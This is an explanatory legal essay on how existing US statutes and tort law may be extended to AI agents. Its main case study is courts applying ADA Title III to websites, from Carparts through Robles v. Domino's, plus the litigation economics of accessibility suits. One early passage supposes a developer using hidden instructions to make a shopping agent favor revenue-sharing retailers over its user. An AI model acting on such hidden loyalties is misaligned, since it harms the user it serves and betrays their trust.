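# Will liability for AI agents come from old statutes? The record of website accessibility law and the first AI cases

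## Old statutes, new technology, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that runs on an artificial intelligence model and takes actions toward a goal a person sets. Besides answering in text as a chatbot does, an agent can use a web browser, fill in forms, run code and spend money. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries and book flights by typing and clicking in a browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) mentions Operator along with LinkedIn's hiring assistants and Devin, which the startup Cognition offers as a kind of software engineer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents.

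No general US statute settles who pays when an AI agent's mistake costs someone money or a job. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, published in June 2026, calls the question unsettled but predicts that courts will answer it mostly with existing law. Congress is considering bills on AI agents, but plaintiffs are already suing. An earlier Frankfurt Kurnit post lists the grounds they use now or may soon use. Most are older than the technology, and they include wiretapping statutes, computer fraud statutes, civil rights law and ordinary negligence.

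The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 does not mention websites, yet plaintiffs now use it to bring thousands of suits a year over websites that disabled people cannot use. Whether old statutes will be applied to AI agents in the same way depends a good deal on how judges interpret their wording and on who was involved with the agent when the harm happened.

### A shopping agent and the parties around it

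Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find waterproof hiking boots in her size for under $150, delivered by Friday. The agent breaks the request into steps (search, compare, choose, check out) and carries them out with tools such as a browser or a shop's ordering system. Depending on how she and the maker set it up, it either asks her before paying or pays without asking. Now suppose a $400 pair arrives and the shop will not take it back.

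A model developer trained the AI model that the shopping agent runs on. A product maker built the agent by writing its standing instructions, choosing its tools and deciding whether it must ask before it pays. One company often does both jobs, and the word "developer" usually covers both. The woman is the user, who set the goal and handed over her card details. The shop, the card issuer and anyone else the agent's actions affect are third parties.

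Her purchase involves no deployer, meaning a business that uses an AI system in its own operations. The boot shop would be a deployer if it had installed the same agent on its site to serve customers. An employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants is also a deployer.

Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections murky, so it is unclear who bears the $400 loss. Better records would help, and Google has designed a payment protocol whose records can show what information each participant in a disputed purchase had. But according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the protocol does not help a user whose agent buys something the user never approved. Even with a record of what happened, a legal rule is needed to determine who pays.

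The word "agent" suggests one such rule. Agency law governs people and companies that act for others, and lawyers usually take its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of judge-made law. Under that definition, a principal agrees to have someone else, the legal agent, act for it and under its control, and the legal agent consents. What the legal agent does within its authority then binds the principal in dealings with third parties.

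Software fits agency law badly because a legal agent has to be a person, which can include a company, and has to consent. Under the Restatement, a computer program is only an instrument of whoever uses it. Frankfurt Kurnit therefore expects courts to skip the question of what the AI system is and ask whether the human or company behind it authorized the act. The old categories still work fairly well for that question. A spending limit in the settings looks like express authority. If the woman has let the agent buy things for months without objecting, a court might find implied authority. If she knowingly keeps the boots and wears them, she may have ratified the purchase.

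The developer's legal role is harder to define. A developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. A legal agent who did this to a principal would have a problem under the duty of loyalty, which Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* ranks among the highest duties the law imposes. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law cannot deal adequately with developers in this position and proposes reworking its existing duties to cover them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, put more trust in engineering because they think the technical ties between developers and AI agents already constrain the agents, in some ways more tightly than the law constrains human agents. They may be right, but that does not resolve Lee's concern, because a developer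 with enough control to keep an agent loyal to its user also has enough control to make it loyal to someone else.

### Statutes and judge-made law

American liability law comes from statutes, which legislatures enact, and the common law, which judges build through their decisions. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as carelessness and defective products, is mostly common law. *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for Congress (Brannon 2023), explains that judges in common-law cases reason by example, asking whether the rule of an earlier decision should apply to the facts. When applying a statute, they must work out what the enacted words mean and follow them, even if another result would seem fairer.

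This is why tort law does not need to be extended to cover AI agents. A court hearing a claim against the maker of the shopping agent asks whether the maker owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable harm. It does not need a text that mentions AI agents. Courts have applied this test to new machines for more than a century, and according to Justice Speakers Institute's *AI Tort Liability*, they can apply it to autonomous software too.

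A serious objection is that an agent may do something nobody programmed or predicted, which makes foreseeability and causation hard to prove. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts this difficulty but thinks scholars have exaggerated it into a claim that AI is unlike anything the law has dealt with. Herbosch argues that the special problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and that tort law has tools for them. On this view, courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect and borrow from medical malpractice cases, where causation is often just as unclear.

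I think the objection is unlikely to keep a plaintiff out of court, but it would make a case expensive to win.

The standard of care also changes over time. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that a company that deploys a fairly autonomous system with light oversight may look reasonable today and negligent in a few years, once better practices have spread.

Statutes are less flexible than tort law, but they can offer plaintiffs things that tort law does not, such as protection from discrimination or a fixed sum in damages for each violation. So plaintiffs ask courts to apply statutes to things their drafters did not have in mind. A court that does this has made a statutory extension.

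### Four questions for every extension

A plaintiff who wants an old statute to cover a new technology has to get past four separate questions.

The wording of an old statute may not cover AI agents. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that consumer protection laws assume a human buyer who receives disclosures and weighs them before paying. If an AI agent scrolls past a "no returns" notice and the buyer never sees it, it is unclear whether the shop has disclosed anything to her.

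**Who is the responsible party?** A statute usually binds a named class, such as employers or the owners of a business. Software does not belong to any such class, and liability falls on people and institutions. A transaction made through an AI agent may involve a user, a shop, a product maker and a model developer. A court may agree that the statute covers the transaction and still dismiss the case because the plaintiff sued a party outside the class.

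Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* sets out the possible standards of liability, from strict liability, where care is no defense, through negligence and recklessness to intentional wrongdoing. A court can also decide that a statute applies without saying what conduct would satisfy it. Owners of private websites have faced this problem for years because no federal technical standard defines when a site is accessible enough.

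**Who can sue, and for what?** Some statutes leave enforcement to a government agency. Others create a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue. The remedy may be money or only an order to stop. Under a fee-shifting rule, the losing defendant pays the plaintiff's lawyers, which can make a suit over a $400 pair of boots worth a lawyer's time. This last question gets the least attention in writing about AI, but it probably has the most effect on the number of suits.

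### How judges read old words

Law students learn about the wording problem from an imaginary rule, "No vehicles in the park." The rule clearly bans a minivan. Brannon discusses harder cases, including bicycles, an ambulance on a call, a drone, and a wartime truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

Judges take two main approaches to such cases. Textualists ask what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean. Purposivists ask what problem the legislature was trying to solve and choose the reading that helps solve it. Both camps use many of the same tools, including dictionaries, the rest of the statute and the record of debates in Congress, and differ mainly in how much weight they give each one.

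The methods can lead to opposite results, as they did in *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018). The government wanted to tax railroad workers' stock options under a 1937 law that taxed "any form of money remuneration", and the Supreme Court ruled against it, five to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "money" meant a medium of exchange in 1937, as it does now, and that people don't usually buy groceries with stock. Justice Breyer, dissenting, looked at how the options worked. About half of the employees at the railroads in the case used a method that put the cash from their options directly into their bank accounts, like a paycheck.

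An aside in the opinion matters more for new technology. The majority had no doubt that electronic pay transfers would count as money under the 1937 law, although they may not have been common at the time. Gorsuch wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, but that "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world." Textualism can therefore apply an old law to later inventions, though the result depends heavily on how general a word the drafters chose.

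The Supreme Court had already said something similar about the Americans with Disabilities Act in *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998). Ronald Yeskey, a Pennsylvania prisoner, could have earned parole in six months by completing a boot camp, but the state rejected him because of his history of high blood pressure. He sued under the part of the Act that covers public entities. The state argued that Congress had never envisioned the Act's use in prisons. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that this was irrelevant where the text was clear. An application that Congress did not expect "does not demonstrate ambiguity. It demonstrates breadth." That reasoning helps plaintiffs who apply a broadly worded statute to new technology, but not those whose statute is narrow or unclear.

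For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, required a court that found a statute ambiguous to accept any reasonable reading by the federal agency in charge of it. An agency could therefore also extend an old law to a new technology by rule, and the courts would often uphold the rule.

The Supreme Court closed that route in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had ordered the owners of herring boats to pay for the observers on board, at up to $710 a day, under a statute that made certain other fleets pay but did not mention herring boats. Two appeals courts upheld the order, one of them expressly under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three and held that judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves.

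Agencies keep some influence. Courts must still respect a real grant of discretion from Congress, and earlier decisions that rested on *Chevron* stand. Courts can also give an agency's view "weight" or "respect", depending on how persuasive it is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* covers 91 decisions from the first 14 months. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57 percent, compared with 70 percent or more in studies of the *Chevron* years. Those studies looked at different cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Within the 91 decisions, agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute's words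 clear.

Courts can still read old statutes broadly after *Loper Bright*. Gluck (2025), in *A year after Loper Bright*, cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Gun Control Act of 1968 lets the government regulate kits of weapon parts. The Court interpreted the statute itself before noting that the agency had long read it the same way.

Gluck also points out that under *Chevron* the meaning of an ambiguous law could change with the administration, whereas a single best reading stays the same once a court has found it. If an appeals court decides whether a decades-old statute covers AI agents, new regulators will not be able to undo that decision, and changing it will take the Supreme Court or Congress.

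## How courts brought websites under the Americans with Disabilities Act

Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in July 1990, before any website existed. Title III of the act covers private businesses by category. To apply it to a website, a judge must therefore fit the site, or the business behind it, into a category written with shops, hotels and offices in mind.

### The words of Title III

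The general rule bars disability discrimination in the "full and equal enjoyment" of the goods, services and other benefits "of any place of public accommodation". It applies to anyone who owns, leases or operates the place. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lists twelve categories of private business, each with examples and a catch-all. One category covers bakeries, grocery stores, clothing stores and any "other sales or rental establishment". Another includes laundromats, banks, travel services, lawyers' offices and hospitals, and ends with "other service establishment". Judges can use the catch-alls to include businesses that resemble the examples, but they cannot add new categories.

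Crowell & Moring's *What Is a Place* points out that Congress never defined "place". The definition describes public accommodations as "private entities", and "place" matters mainly in the general rule, so lawyers can argue about how much weight to give it. The word "of" also turned out to matter, because the rule covers the services "of" a place. A shop's delivery service is a service of the shop, even though the customer enjoys it at home.

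A more detailed clause, on communication, defines discrimination to include failing to take the steps needed to keep a disabled person from being excluded "because of the absence of auxiliary aids and services". Auxiliary aids include sign-language interpreters, readers and captions. Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues also count accessible websites and apps in *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*. The clause excuses a business if the aid would fundamentally alter what it offers or impose an undue burden. It suits website cases well because a site usually excludes blind customers by leaving them unable to find out what is on the page, rather than by turning them away outright.

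### Insurance cases before the web

The ruling that plaintiffs in website cases rely on most came from a dispute over health insurance. Ronald Senter, who had HIV, ran Carparts, a small auto-parts distributor in New Hampshire that got its health coverage through a trade association's plan. In 1990 the association announced that it would cap benefits for AIDS-related illness at $25,000, while the lifetime limit for other illnesses stayed at $1 million. Senter sued, and died while the case was pending. The trial judge dismissed the claim because a health plan is not a physical place.

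The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed in *Carparts Distribution Center v. Automotive Wholesaler's Association of New England* (1994). The court noted that the list includes "travel service". Many travel agents dealt with customers by phone and mail in 1990, so the court reasoned that Congress must have meant to include some businesses whose customers never visit in person. It also thought it irrational to protect people who buy a service at a counter but not those who buy it by telephone. It found the wording ambiguous at worst and relied on the Act's purpose to interpret it. The First Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the cap itself was illegal.

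Three other appeals courts soon rejected this approach in cases with nearly identical facts. In each, an employee had a disability policy that paid for about two years for mental illness and much longer for physical illness. The Sixth Circuit (*Parker v. Metropolitan Life*, 1997), the Third (*Ford v. Schering-Plough*, 1998) and the Ninth (*Weyer v. Twentieth Century Fox*, 2000) all ruled for the insurers, reasoning that the employee had received the policy through a job and had not bought it at an insurance office. The *Weyer* court applied an old rule of interpretation, that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. Because "place" appears in Title III with hotels, bars and zoos, the court held that the law required some connection between the service and a physical place, which became the nexus test.

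The Seventh Circuit agreed with the First Circuit in passing in *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999). Judge Richard Posner included a "Web site" in a list of facilities, in physical space or "electronic space", that could not exclude disabled people. The plaintiffs were challenging caps on AIDS benefits and lost on another ground, so his remark was not binding.

By then the Justice Department, which enforces Title III, had taken a position too. In 1996 Deval Patrick, the head of its Civil Rights Division, wrote to Senator Tom Harkin that businesses covered by the Act had to communicate effectively with disabled customers on the internet, just as they had to elsewhere. Patrick assumed that the business was already covered, so his letter did little to clarify whether the Act applied to a company with no premises.

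### Target and Netflix

In 2002 a federal judge in Florida dismissed an early website suit against Southwest Airlines, reasoning that a website has no location and so cannot be a "place" under the Act.

The National Federation of the Blind made a narrower argument in its suit against Target. Blind customers use screen readers, programs that read a page's text and labels aloud. Target.com had images with no text descriptions, and shoppers needed a mouse to complete a purchase. The Federation argued that the site was a service of Target's stores, where customers could pick up photo orders and prescriptions they had placed online. Target answered that the Act covered only access to the stores themselves. In 2006 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal court in San Francisco rejected that argument because the Act covers the services "of" a place of public accommodation, not just services "in"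 one. She let the claim proceed to the extent that the site's defects kept blind people from enjoying what the stores offered, and dismissed the rest. Target settled in 2008, agreeing to fix the site and pay $6 million to California class members.

*National Association of the Deaf v. Netflix* (2012) went further, because Netflix had no stores. Most of its streaming films and programs lacked captions. Judge Michael Ponsor, sitting in Massachusetts, where *Carparts* is binding, ruled that a streaming service could qualify as a place of entertainment, a rental establishment or a service establishment. Netflix objected that people watch its films in private homes. Ponsor used the same reasoning as Patel and answered that the films were still services "of" Netflix. The parties then signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, that required Netflix to caption its whole streaming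 library by 2014.

A month after Ponsor's ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed a deaf customer's suit over the same missing captions. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2015 because Netflix's service had no connection to a physical place. Netflix still captioned its films everywhere, since it had little reason to caption them only for Massachusetts. A favorable ruling from one court can therefore be enough for plaintiffs when a defendant offers the same product nationwide.

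### The rule the Justice Department never finished

None of these rulings defined an accessible website. The closest thing to a definition was the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), first published in 1999 by the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body. WCAG consists of testable criteria, such as that images need a text alternative and that ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background. Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA, and AA became the usual target.

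The Justice Department began work on a binding rule in 2010 with an early request for comments, called an advance notice, that covered both private businesses and state and local governments. The notice drew about 400 comments, according to the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). The department split the project in 2015 and issued a second notice, for governments only, in 2016. In December 2017 it withdrew both notices, saying it was evaluating whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate". When members of Congress asked for clarity the following year, the department replied that the Act still applied to websites without a regulation, that businesses had flexibility in how to comply, and that failing to meet a voluntary standard did not necessarily mean breaking the law.

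That reply could reassure businesses, since missing a WCAG criterion would not prove a violation, but it also meant they could not prove compliance by meeting every criterion.

### A pizza order reaches the Ninth Circuit

Guillermo Robles, who is blind, tried at least twice to order a customized pizza from a nearby Domino's through the company's website and app, but could not do it with a screen reader. He sued in 2016 and asked the court to order Domino's to comply with WCAG. The trial judge agreed that Title III covered the site and the app. But according to Duane Morris' *ADA Title II Digital Accessibility Deadlines Extended by One Year*, the judge still ruled for Domino's, because holding it liable without clear standards would violate its right to due process.

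The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019). The website and app easily met the nexus test because customers used them to get food from physical restaurants, and the auxiliary aids clause required Domino's to make visual material available to blind customers. The judges did not decide whether Title III covers parts of a site that do not affect what customers can get at a physical location.

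The Ninth Circuit held that due process entitled Domino's to fair notice of its legal duties, not to "a blueprint for compliance". Domino's had known since 1996 that the Justice Department thought the Act applied to online communication. Robles claimed that Domino's violated the Act because blind people could not order online, not because it failed to meet WCAG. A court that agreed with him could still require WCAG compliance as a remedy. The judges also refused to wait for the department to write a rule, since it had just abandoned the attempt.

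That reasoning holds up for a site on which a blind customer cannot buy anything, because nobody needs a technical standard to see that an unusable order form denies service. It is weaker in marginal cases. A company might repair its checkout but leave some images unlabeled, and it could not tell from *Robles* whether it had done enough.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Domino's appeal in October 2019, which left the question open outside the Ninth Circuit. Back in the trial court, Domino's argued that Robles could have ordered by telephone. The new judge rejected this argument because Robles had twice waited on hold for more than 45 minutes. In 2021, the judge ordered Domino's to make the site comply with WCAG 2.0. The parties settled in 2022.

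### Winn-Dixie and the vacated opinion

Juan Carlos Gil, also blind, had shopped for years at Winn-Dixie, a Florida grocery chain. Its website let customers refill prescriptions for pickup and load coupons onto a loyalty card, but not buy anything. Gil could not use either feature with a screen reader. After a trial in 2017, one of the first over an inaccessible website, the judge found the site "heavily integrated" with the stores and ordered Winn-Dixie to meet WCAG 2.0.

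In April 2021 a panel of the Eleventh Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Its central holding, as quoted by the law firm Troutman, was that public accommodations "are limited to actual, physical places". Gil could still have won under an earlier Eleventh Circuit decision, which recognized "intangible barriers" that keep disabled people from enjoying a physical place. The majority found no such barrier because Gil could refill prescriptions and use coupons in person, and had shopped at the stores for years. Judge Jill Pryor dissented. She argued that the site's quicker refills and easier discounts were privileges and advantages of the stores, which the Act requires blind customers to be able to enjoy equally with sighted ones.

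The dissent's reading fits the text better. Title III bars unequal enjoyment of a place's "privileges" and "advantages" as well as exclusion from the place. A customer who has to queue for a refill that others order from home is at a disadvantage.

In December 2021 the Eleventh Circuit vacated the panel opinion because the trial judge's injunction had expired during the appeal, which made the case moot. Lawyers still cite the opinion, but it is not binding. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, one of the busiest states for these suits, therefore has no precedent on websites. Trial judges there apply a loose version of the nexus test. In *Herrera v. Beach Jads*, a blind man won against a clothing store because its website was an "intangible barrier" to the shop (Nakata, 2026, *August 2026 Accessibility Legal Update*). The store never defended itself, so the ruling is weak evidence of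 how a contested case would end.

### Businesses that exist only online

Courts now mostly agree that Title III covers the website of a business with a physical location, at least when the site helps customers use that location. They disagree about whether it covers the websites of businesses without one.

In *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that a website with no connection to a physical place is not a place of public accommodation. Abelardo Martinez, a blind man, had sued a company that sold laundry products only through its website. He sued under the state's civil rights law, which treats any violation of the federal Act as a violation of state law. The court found the Act's text unclear but noted that Congress and the Justice Department had known of the confusion for years without fixing it, and it declined to act in their place. *Advertising Law Tool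 Kit* (Reiter and Mazanec, 2026) describes a California ruling that rules out both the federal and the state claim. Launey and Vu, lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, which tracks these suits, think this is probably why California's federal courts received four website suits in 2025 and New York's received 1,021.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has never decided whether Title III covers websites. Trial judges who think it does cite the court's ruling in *Pallozzi v. Allstate* (1999), which let a couple sue an insurer that had refused them life insurance because of mental illness. The court reasoned that Title III guarantees more than physical access. The law firm Blank Rome argues that judges stretched *Pallozzi* to websites after suits multiplied in 2017. The criticism is partly fair, since Title III's list of public accommodations includes insurance offices but not websites.

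A minority of New York judges have gone the other way. In *Winegard v. Newsday* (2021), which Adler covers in *New York District Court Ruling May Provide Relief to Some Companies*, the judge ruled for a newspaper that had no offices open to the public. In *Mejia v. High Brew Coffee* (2024), Laura Taylor Swain, then the chief federal trial judge in Manhattan, held that a stand-alone website does not count as a place under the Act. But Launey and Vu wrote in March 2026 that most New York judges who had faced the issue still found online-only businesses covered. A Second Circuit decision would matter most, but that court has had fewer chances to rule lately because trial judges have been dismissing more suits over standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a real injury.

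Courts elsewhere have taken somewhat firmer positions. A federal court in Minnesota held in early 2025 that Title III covers web-only businesses, according to UsableNet's *ADA Website Compliance Lawsuit Tracker*. Nakata thinks the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, now seems settled on requiring a physical place. In August 2026 a judge in Philadelphia dismissed a claim against GoDaddy, a web hosting company, because the plaintiff could not identify any physical premises. The judge did not allow an amended complaint because no amendment could fix that problem.

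| Court | Leading case | What the plaintiff wanted | Does Title III cover online-only businesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | *Carparts* (1994) | Equal health benefits | Probably |
| Second Circuit | *Pallozzi* (1999) | Life insurance | Undecided; most New York trial judges think so |
| Third Circuit | *Ford* (1998) | Equal disability benefits | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Parker* (1997) | Equal disability benefits | Probably not |
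| Seventh Circuit | *Doe* (1999) | Equal health benefits | Probably |
| Ninth Circuit | *Weyer* (2000), *Robles* (2019) | Equal disability benefits; a pizza | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Gil* (2021), vacated | Refills and coupons | Undecided |
| California Court of Appeal | *Martinez* (2022) | Laundry products | No |

Lawyers disagree about how many circuits are on each side because few of these cases concerned websites. BCLP's *SDNY Chief Judge Holds That Stand-Alone Website Is Not a Place* puts four circuits, including the Eleventh, in a majority that requires a connection to a physical place. Sommerfield and colleagues think that only the Ninth has directly addressed online-only businesses and that the others have only hinted at their views. The second count is safer because it leaves out the vacated *Gil* opinion and doesn't treat a ruling about a disability insurance policy as a ruling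 about a shop.

### Testing the two readings

Plaintiffs have a respectable textual argument. The definition of public accommodation covers "private entities", not buildings, and it includes travel services and broad catch-all phrases. The Supreme Court held in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001) that judges should read the definition's twelve categories liberally. In *Yeskey*, the prison boot camp case, it reasoned that an application Congress did not expect shows only that a text is broad. On this reading, an online clothing store can plausibly be treated as an ordinary "sales establishment".

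The best counterargument is that Congress knew about businesses that sold remotely in 1990 and named none of them in the law. Americans had been buying from mail-order catalogs for a century, and by then they also bought by telephone and from television shopping channels. Hinshaw's *Federal Judge in New York Rules That an Online-Only Website Is Not a Place of Public Accommodation* reports that this was part of the reasoning in *Mejia*. The omission also weakens the analogy with electronic pay, which the Supreme Court was ready to treat as "money" under a 1937 law. Electronic pay was a new form of something that law already covered, whereas an online-only shop is arguably a new form of the mail-order catalog, which the 1990 law seems to have left out. The 1990 law does list a "travel service", but that doesn't fully answer the argument, because a travel agency was then usually an office on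 a shopping street.

The Act's purpose more clearly favors covering websites. Congress wanted disabled people to take part in ordinary economic life, much of which is now online. The nexus test also produces odd results. A retailer with one small showroom must make all or most of its online shop usable by blind customers, while a far larger competitor with no showroom has no such duty. If the retailer closes the showroom, its duty ends.

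Plaintiffs often support the purposive reading with a 1990 House committee report, which stated that accommodations should "keep pace with the rapidly changing technology of the times". Ponsor relied on it in the Netflix case. But the committee was writing about the accommodations and services that disabled people receive, such as better hearing devices, not about which businesses have to provide them. The statement therefore gives more support for reading "auxiliary aids" to include accessible web pages than for treating a company without premises as a public accommodation. Congress also deliberately limited the Act's coverage. It exempted inns with five rooms or fewer whose owner lives on the premises, and gave small firms extra time before anyone could sue them.

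What Congress has done since then is an unreliable guide to whether Title III already covers websites. In May 2025, Representative Pete Sessions introduced H.R. 3417, a bipartisan bill that would affirm that Title III covers digital spaces whether or not they have a physical location. Supporters of coverage can cite the word "affirm" as a sign that the law already applies, while opponents can argue that the bill would be unnecessary if it did.

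So the statute's text supports the nexus test for websites tied to physical places. It also weighs, less strongly, against covering online-only businesses, while the statute's purpose favors covering them. The outcome of an online-only case will probably depend on the judge's method of interpretation. The Supreme Court has not taken up the question, but most of its current members are textualists, which would give an online-only defendant reason for optimism there. The Justice Department has long supported coverage, but its view would carry less weight than it did before *Loper Bright*.

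### How WCAG became the standard anyway

Lawyers needed a standard to cite in complaints and settlements, and WCAG was available. The Justice Department's 2014 settlement with the online grocer Peapod required WCAG 2.0 at level AA, and its 2022 settlement with the pharmacy chain CVS, over a website for booking COVID-19 vaccinations, required version 2.1. Judges also cited WCAG in their orders, including the one in *Gil*. Sommerfield and colleagues report that most companies now aim for level AA, usually of the current version, 2.2.

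A plaintiff usually lists a site's failures to meet WCAG as evidence that it is unusable. Most defendants settle and promise to meet WCAG by a certain date, so very few judges rule on whether Title III requires it. The next plaintiff can then cite those settlements as evidence of normal practice. Outside the cases that end in a court order, defendants agree to WCAG because disputing it in court is expensive.

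Following the guidelines can still help a defendant. A blog that Vu co-edits at Seyfarth Shaw describes a recent New York suit over a site that sold sunglasses. The complaint cited missing image descriptions, unclear labels and other departures from WCAG. The company submitted a sworn statement that it had worked with an accessibility consultant since 2023, had received one of the consultant's highest scores and had fixed the one minor problem it found. Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. The decision is limited because the plaintiff offered no evidence in reply, but it suggests that documented work toward WCAG can serve as a partial defense even though no regulation makes it one.

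### A federal standard for governments, and its moving deadline

Title II, the part of the Act that covers state and local governments, did not get a web rule until April 2024. The rule adopted WCAG 2.1 level AA for the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. It had a firmer legal basis than a similar rule for private businesses would have had, because Title II protects access to a government's services, programs, and activities and does not mention places. A city's online permit system is therefore covered whether or not it has a nexus to city hall.

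Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until April 24, 2026, to comply. Four days before that deadline, the Justice Department extended it to April 26, 2027. It also extended the deadline for smaller governments and special districts from April 2027 to April 26, 2028. The Department of Health and Human Services gave organizations that receive its funding a similar one-year extension.

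The Justice Department gave several reasons. It said that it had overestimated the staff and technology governments would have, and that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It worried about lawsuits, including suits paid for by foreign interests. It also objected that the WCAG page cited in the 2024 rule links to explanatory material that can change at any time, so governments lacked fair notice of what the rule required. Domino's had made the same fair-notice argument, which the department now adopted after telling businesses for two decades that the Act already bound them. The argument is less convincing here because the rule fixes the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 as the standard, and the linked pages only explain it.

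*NFB v. DOJ* (2026), a complaint the National Federation of the Blind filed in Maryland federal court on May 21, challenges both delays. The Federation argues that the agencies had no good reason to skip the usual public comment, and that the Justice Department relied on information that was not actually new. It asks the court to restore the original dates.

Opponents of the rule want it withdrawn. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Recommends That DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026) claims that, under *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the department exceeded its authority. *West Virginia* requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance. The *Loper Bright* argument looks weak because Congress directed the Attorney General to write regulations for Title II, and since 2024 agencies have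 usually won where a court found that Congress had given them such discretion.

The rule's requirements may change before anyone has to follow them. Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Casts Doubt On New ADA Rules* (2026) reports that the department might propose revisions within a year, and the department's August 2026 agenda still listed a plan to make parts of the rule "less burdensome". Launey and Vu (2025) found that the department also planned to review its regulations under Title II and Title III, with no timetable.

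Private businesses still have no website accessibility rule. The department had been expected to adapt the 2024 rule for Title III, but the Biden administration ran out of time. President Trump's order that agencies repeal ten regulations for each new one makes a Title III rule unlikely soon. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, Vu still expected no new Title III regulation in the last two years of Trump's term.

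## Who files website accessibility suits and what they cost

The Justice Department does little to enforce Title III online. Jenkins, Launey and Egan (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, write that the department has been less active on business websites under the current administration. Enforcement falls to private plaintiffs, most of them blind, and to a fairly small group of lawyers.

### From scan to settlement

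Many cases start with software that checks a page's code for known errors, such as images without text descriptions. According to *Why Small Businesses Are Targets for ADA Website Lawsuits*, by an accessibility consultancy, plaintiffs' firms use free scanners like this to choose whom to sue. A scan takes seconds, and a lawyer can paste the list of errors into a demand letter. If a homepage has few errors, the firm tries another business. Defense lawyer John Magliery told UsableNet for *The Economics of ADA Website Claims* that, before sending anything, the plaintiff's lawyer has also estimated the company's defense costs and its willingness to fight.

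Both accounts come from people who advise defendants, but the complaints tend to fit them. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* describes the complaint in the New York sunglasses case as typical. The complaint named a product and a date, listed WCAG failures that a scanner could detect, and said the plaintiff would return once the site worked. The product and date help show an injury, and the promise to return helps show that a court order would help the plaintiff.

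The business then decides whether to fight or settle. Moneywise describes a Florida flower shop with five workers whose owner first took the letter for a scam. The shop settled because its lawyer said going to court would cost more, and it paid more than $7,000 in total for the settlement and legal fees. Equal Entry's *Small Business in Maine Pulled into Website Accessibility Lawsuit* describes a business that also suspected a scam before it settled for $9,000. The blind man who sued it had his name on more than 100 federal suits in New York.

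Those sums look typical. *ADA Website Compliance Lawsuit Settlement Amounts* puts the usual settlement at $5,000 to $20,000, and often less than $5,000 for small businesses. The estimate comes from a consultant's conversations with clients and defense lawyers. Better figures are hard to get because the parties usually keep their settlements private.

### What a plaintiff can win

A private plaintiff who wins under Title III gets a court order to fix the problem but no damages. The business also pays the plaintiff's lawyers.

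Some state and city laws add damages to what plaintiffs can seek under the federal Act. California's civil rights law, the Unruh Act, makes violators of the federal Act liable for damages. BCLP's *California Federal Court Holds Domino's Website Violates the ADA* (2021) explains that the judge who ordered Domino's to fix its site limited Guillermo Robles to $4,000. New York plaintiffs often add a claim under the city's Human Rights Law. Midpage's *Fernandez v. Vanilla Chip, LLC* (2025) summarizes one such case, in which a visually impaired customer of a supplement shop sought an injunction under the federal Act and also damages. Rabia Belt, a legal historian at Stanford, says in The Washington Post's *Why disabled people struggle to book hotels* (2023) that state damages help explain why disability suits cluster in certain states.

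A winning plaintiff collects little or nothing, so the lawyer's fee is usually the largest sum at stake. A lawyer can make a living from these cases only by handling many of them cheaply.

### Why limited remedies produce serial suits

Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor, argued in *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies* (2006) that the law's limits produce this pattern. He was writing about ramps and restrooms, before website suits were common.

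The argument is that businesses ignore the Act because an owner may overestimate the cost of a ramp, or may correctly judge that a few more customers will not pay for it. Only a realistic threat of a suit changes that calculation. But a ramp won by one wheelchair user benefits all the others too, so no individual has enough reason to bear the cost of suing. The government did not make up for the missing private suits, since the Justice Department had reached only 107 Title III settlements in ten years.

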